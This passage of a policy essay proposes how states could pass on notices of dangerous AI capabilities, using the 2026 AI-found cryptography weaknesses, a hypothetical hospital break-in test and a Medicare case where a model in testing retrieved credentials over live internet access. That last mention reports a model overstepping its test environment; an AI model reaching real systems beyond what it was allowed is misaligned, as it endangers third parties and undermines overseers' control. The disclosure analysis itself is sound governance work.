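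Sending the message need not take long. In 1959 the American government set up a system called CRITIC to carry urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, it cut the time such reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one, according to a declassified report that Hastings-Woodhouse cites. CRITIC worked within one government, with agreed message formats and priority over other traffic. Officials warning another state will spend most of the four days deciding what they are willing to say.

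If the first signal about Mythos Preview had come on 24 February, when staff began using the model widely, other governments would have received an early notice by 10 March, four weeks before the public announcement. If an independent team had confirmed the finding within 28 days, a formal notice would have followed by 27 March. If the first signal came later, governments would have had less advance notice.

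For the Medicare break-in, the developer would have had seven days to check the logs and another 24 hours to report. Australia would have heard by 27 June, 75 days before OpenAI's email.

Developers would probably resist the seven-day deadline for checking logs more than any other. The week before the Australian inquiry's hearing, OpenAI said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data on possible incidents, using around 7,000 specialised chips and spending more than $500,000 a day. A small company could not afford that. But OpenAI was searching a backlog from tests it had not monitored closely enough, and it has since blocked live internet access in the affected research environments and expanded its monitoring. A tester who records every connection leaving the test environment has far less to read. States could therefore allow more time for tests on isolated machines, where the worst likely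 outcome is a late laboratory finding, and keep the seven days for any test with a live internet connection.

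## Writing the notice and choosing who receives it

Under the timetable, officials have four days to turn a developer's report into an early notice and decide who should receive it. The oldest detailed plan for passing on such findings was written for domestic use in the United States.

### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a routine for reporting "dual-use capabilities", abilities of an AI model that people could use for serious harm but also for defence. The idea comes from software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately and gives it time to issue a fix before publishing. The paper's examples, taken from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, include helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction and automating cyberattacks.

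The plan had three roles:

- **Finders** discover the ability. They include developers and independent researchers.
- **A coordinator**, a clearinghouse inside the American government, receives their reports and passes on the noteworthy ones. Some reports would be compulsory and others voluntary.
- **Defenders** act on them. Government agencies would secure weak points, developers would reduce the immediate risk, and companies that rent out computing power could tighten security and keep records.

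In one worked example, a developer finds a hacking ability in a model before release, and the government and the company use it to protect critical infrastructure. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the ability becomes public. Anthropic did something similar two years later with Project Glasswing, but chose the defenders itself.

Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Under a vague definition, a company that fears being punished for not reporting may report everything, while one that is unsure its report would be legally protected may report nothing.

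President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, ending the compulsory reports that the plan was meant to build on. California and New York have since created their own reporting offices, and Trump's June 2026 order set up a voluntary clearinghouse for software flaws. The National Security Agency (NSA) seems to have taken on much of the coordinator's role for capabilities without a public mandate. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them.

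According to its web summary, the plan in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* covers only American companies, law and government. If reports were sent abroad, the American coordinator could only advise a foreign ministry, whereas at home it can rely on a lead agency to act. It could not punish a foreign official who leaked a report, and an American promise of legal protection would not bind a foreign court. Some foreign defenders also work for governments that would like to use the reported capability themselves.

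### The cryptography findings

Much of the internet's encryption depends on mathematical problems that, as far as anyone knows, no computer can solve in a useful time. In 2026, AI models began to find weaknesses in this encryption.

In July 2026, Anthropic openly published two attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. One is on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other is on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so no government needed a private warning.

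The next findings did affect systems in use. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the American government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. According to VandeHei, these conversations began in the summer, and Google took part to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

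The NSA reportedly responded by asking OpenAI and Anthropic to halt the work and leave any further research to a small team that coordinates with the agency, according to a New York Times account summarised by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei adds that intelligence officials feared China could steal the results, and that it is unclear whether every laboratory complied. The joint statement announced no pause. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, reported that the agency was considering tighter restrictions.

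Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argued that week for careful disclosure but against slowing research. The companies cited her argument in their statement, reasoning that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. This is a strong objection to a long pause, because defenders also need the research to learn which systems to replace first. It is a weaker objection to the small team, which would continue the work while giving spies fewer people to target. A duty to notify should be separate from any power to halt research, because a developer that expects a report to end its project has a good reason not to send one.

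On 2 December, three government agencies, including the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, publicly announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies did not describe the discoveries.

At least one other government had heard privately. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists on 3 December that the centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he would not name the algorithms but confirmed the discovery was new and valid. Andy Burnham's office also agreed with the NSA's assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption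 threat* (2026).

The evidence for other countries is thinner. Germany's cybersecurity agency called for stronger encryption on 3 December, according to Teraz.sk's *BSI vyzval na posilnenie šifrovania údajov pre obavy z vývoja AI* (2026). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security followed on 5 December with *Advances in artificial intelligence reinforce the need to prepare* (2026), which does not mention an American briefing. Canada belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership with the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, so it would be surprising if its government had heard nothing. Most governments probably learned of the findings from the public announcement, as they had with Mythos in April.

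The wait may have done harm. The Canadian centre warns that replacing encryption takes years, and that attackers can collect encrypted information now and unlock it later. Each month without a warning exposes more of the information that a country needs to keep secret for decades. But the companies may have spent much of the autumn checking their results. They have chosen not to publish exact discovery dates, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay was checking and how much was secrecy. A treaty could address this by requiring each sender to deposit a sealed, dated record with a neutral body, to be opened after an agreed period.

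### What to put in and what to leave out

A notice of a laboratory finding needs six pieces of information.

| Field | Put in | Leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Type of capability | What the model can do, and to what kind of target | The flaw it used and the steps it took |
| Test | Setting, attempts, successes, missing defences, who ran it | Prompts, tools and full logs |
| Confidence | A rough probability and the date of the next test | Phrases such as "we cannot rule it out" without a number |
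| Who else may have it | How close other developers seem to be | Intelligence sources |
| Model's status | Who can use it, and with which safeguards | Where the developer keeps the weights |
| Action | What the recipient should do now, and what it need not do | Instructions that reveal the flaw |

The notice's confidence field is hard to support without giving the method away. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that a complete attack that runs in a few hours is easy to check, because the finder can share the code for anyone to run. But if the attack works on a system in use, anyone with the code can also use it to attack that system. A result that only speeds up an attack is harder to check. A computer-checkable proof helps, but an expert still has to confirm that it proves the right statement.

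Sometimes the recipient can set a challenge instead. Country B's testing institute could install the hospital program on its own isolated server, hide a file there, and let country A's model try to fetch it while officials from both countries watch. If the model returns the file, country B knows the ability is real without learning how the model got in, provided that country A keeps the logs to itself. In cryptography, the recipient could send a message encrypted with a new key and ask for its contents. This test works only if the attack is already practical, and those found in 2026 apparently were not.

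A single word is rarely enough to describe a model's status. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" cybersecurity threshold. It still planned to release the model broadly, at first limiting the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. A notice that called Astra simply "released" or "restricted" would have overstated or understated, respectively, what criminals could get from it.

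A notice can be useful without revealing the attack method if the sender recommends defences that work against a whole class of attacks. The Canadian centre advises organisations to list where they use encryption, ask suppliers when updates will arrive, and start with systems whose information must stay secret for years. An organisation can take these steps without knowing what the weakness is.

Even careful advice can help an attacker. The companies wrote that the replacement standards rest on different mathematics without the same weaknesses, which gives a hostile mathematician a rough idea of where to look. The statement was probably worth including, because organisations might otherwise have doubted the replacements too. For each sentence in a draft, officials can ask whether a defender would act differently after reading it and whether it would save an attacker time. If only the attacker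 would benefit, the sentence should be cut.

A notice that leaves out too much can also confuse its readers. The American agencies wrote on 2 December that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", while the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to new encryption, as Matishak and Martin report. Both statements can be true, since a change that takes years has to start long before the attack arrives. But the headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, shows how easily a reader could take the warning for something worse. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical quantum attack on the replacement standards, which added to the confusion until the NCSC explained on 3 December that this was a separate matter. A sender can prevent much of this confusion by listing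 what has not happened.

### An early notice for the hospital case

Suppose the test log dates the first signal to 1 March. The early notice is then due by 15 March and the independent result by 29 March. Country A might write:

> **Early notice 1, version 1. Provisional and confidential.** 12 March, 09:00 UTC. An unreleased AI model in country A broke into an isolated copy of a patient-records program that hospitals in many countries use. The developer has run the test once, without defenders, and it touched no real hospital. We estimate a 30% chance that the model could help an unskilled criminal break into a working hospital. An independent team will report by 29 March. Only the developer's staff can use the model, but other developers may match this ability within a year. We ask you to install updates, test offline backups and list the hospitals that run patient-records software. We ask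 you not to disconnect systems because of this notice. The program's maker is preparing a patch, and our duty officer can name the program.

Country A leaves the program's name out of the notice because officials will forward it to many people, and one of them may leak the name before the patch is ready. Health ministries need the name to find their exposed hospitals and can get it by calling the duty officer. Country A includes the sentence about disconnecting systems because a mistaken shutdown would do much more harm than the notice itself.

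### Who should receive it

States could send notices to any of four groups.

| Recipients | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Only the exposed states | Few people learn of the danger | The sender decides who is exposed |
| A group of allies | Secure channels already exist | Exposed countries outside the group hear late or never |
| All states, through an international body | Nobody is left out | A leak is likely |
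| Technical institutes first | They can check the finding | Many countries have none |

The nuclear accident convention uses the first approach. This approach would work for the hospital finding, because the program's maker knows where its customers are. It would not narrow the list of recipients much for cryptography, because nearly every country uses the affected systems.

Allies are the easiest to tell. Britain heard about the cryptography findings as an ally, and the Five Eyes warned jointly in June 2026 that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems could be months away. That statement named no company, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. But warnings sent through intelligence channels are subject to secrecy rules. The NCSC is part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, and its officials may not be free to pass a classified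 warning on to a hospital.

Countries left off a warning list may trust the countries on it less. After the American order in June cut off European users of two Anthropic models, the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen told reporters that Europe was "not a security risk". She also called for the EU to depend less on foreign technology, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). The dispute was about access, but a government that learns months later that it was left off a warning list would probably draw a similar conclusion.

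A notice to all states would avoid this, but many might be unable to use it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment used public information, so it could have missed classified arrangements like the one that served Britain. A treaty would still have to require each state to name a contact point first, as the nuclear convention does.

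A notice is more likely to leak as the number of recipients grows. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five recipients, 18% with 20, and 85% with 190. A government that writes to every state should therefore assume that the text will become public.

The cost-loss rule can help decide whether to add one more country. In the hospital example, an early notice sent at a 30% chance of danger prevents 6 units of loss on average. If the extra country has a 1% chance of leaking the notice, leaving it out makes sense only if a leak would do more than 600 units of harm. Leaking a short notice that omits the method could hardly do that much harm. But if the message contains the full test log and the receiving government has a 50% chance of using the attack itself, the threshold drops to 12 units, and leaving that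 government out is easy to justify.

There is a case for deciding what each recipient gets before deciding whom to exclude. A short notice should go to every exposed state, including rivals, but the evidence should go only to institutes that can check and protect it. In practice, allies would often hear first, and a rule could limit their head start to, say, 48 hours. Where the whole world is exposed and the defence is already public, as with threats to encryption, a public warning can replace the short notice.

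Some governments would refuse to warn a rival, however the notice was worded. A treaty could let them withhold a notice from named states if they record the omission and their reasons with the international body. The excluded state would learn nothing, but the body could count the omissions and see whether governments repeatedly left out the same exposed countries.

### Corrections and good-faith reports

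Early notices will often be wrong, so each one needs a version number and the date of the next update. A correction should go to everyone who received the original, including hospitals that country B forwarded it to. It should state what changed, why, and which precautions the recipient can now drop. Under this rule, Services Australia would have heard directly from OpenAI that the model in the Medicare case had retrieved credentials after all.

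The sender should keep withdrawn notices on file, marked as withdrawn. If country A deletes them, nobody can later work out how often its warnings were right. Recipients should also be able to add their own findings. If country B's institute tests the model and puts the danger at 10%, the file should show that estimate alongside country A's, with the tests behind each.

People who report early need some protection, or their lawyers will tell them to wait. O'Brien and colleagues list disincentives to reporting among the main gaps in the American system. They recommend that developers set up clear procedures for outside researchers to report problems, modelled on the policies software firms use for handling reports of flaws.

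A fuller rule would specify that a report is not an admission of fault, as American drug rules do, and would bar regulators from punishing a developer for the finding itself. It would also protect a researcher who broke a model's terms of use to discover a dangerous ability, if the researcher told the developer or the government and did not publish the method.

Legal protection for a company that sends a notice should not cover harm its model has already done, or a report that leaves out facts the company knew. Otherwise a company could send a vague notice to shield itself from a lawsuit. Governments that receive an early notice should agree not to ban a company's products based on that notice alone, because a government that expects a ban has a reason to withhold the notice.

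### Signs that the rule is failing

Late notices are the easiest sign to measure, because the international body can compare the date of each notice with the date of the first signal in the test log. A few late notices may have good explanations. But if most late notices arrive just before a product launch, governments are waiting for the deployment decision, whatever the rule requires.

Silence from a major developer is harder to interpret. Suppose a developer releases four major models a year, and comparable developers send a notice for half of theirs. At that rate, the developer would have about a 6% chance of sending no notices for a year and a 0.4% chance of sending none for two years. If comparable developers send notices for only a quarter of their models, those chances rise to 32% and 10%, so one silent year proves little. Other states should therefore ask questions after the first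 silent year, and ask for an inspection only if the silence continues.

A third sign is that notices follow press reports. In the cryptography case, according to Faisal, the NSA asked for a pause before rumours spread online that Anthropic had broken a major cipher, but the public warning came after the rumours. Britain's private notice could have come before or after them, since Whitehouse gave no date. The register should therefore record when each state first received a private message. If that date usually falls after the first news story, governments are only confirming what their neighbours have already learned from the press.

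A record with no withdrawals is also suspicious. If a government sends early notices when the chance of danger is about 30%, it should have to withdraw most of them. The chance that ten in a row would prove right is about six in a million. A government with such a record is almost certainly holding back notices until it is sure.

None of these signs proves that anyone broke the rule, and the international body is unlikely to have the power to search a company's servers. It could at least have the right to demand a written answer, as a state with suspicions can under Article 11 of the International Law Commission's text. The answer would include dates that inspectors or journalists might later be able to check.
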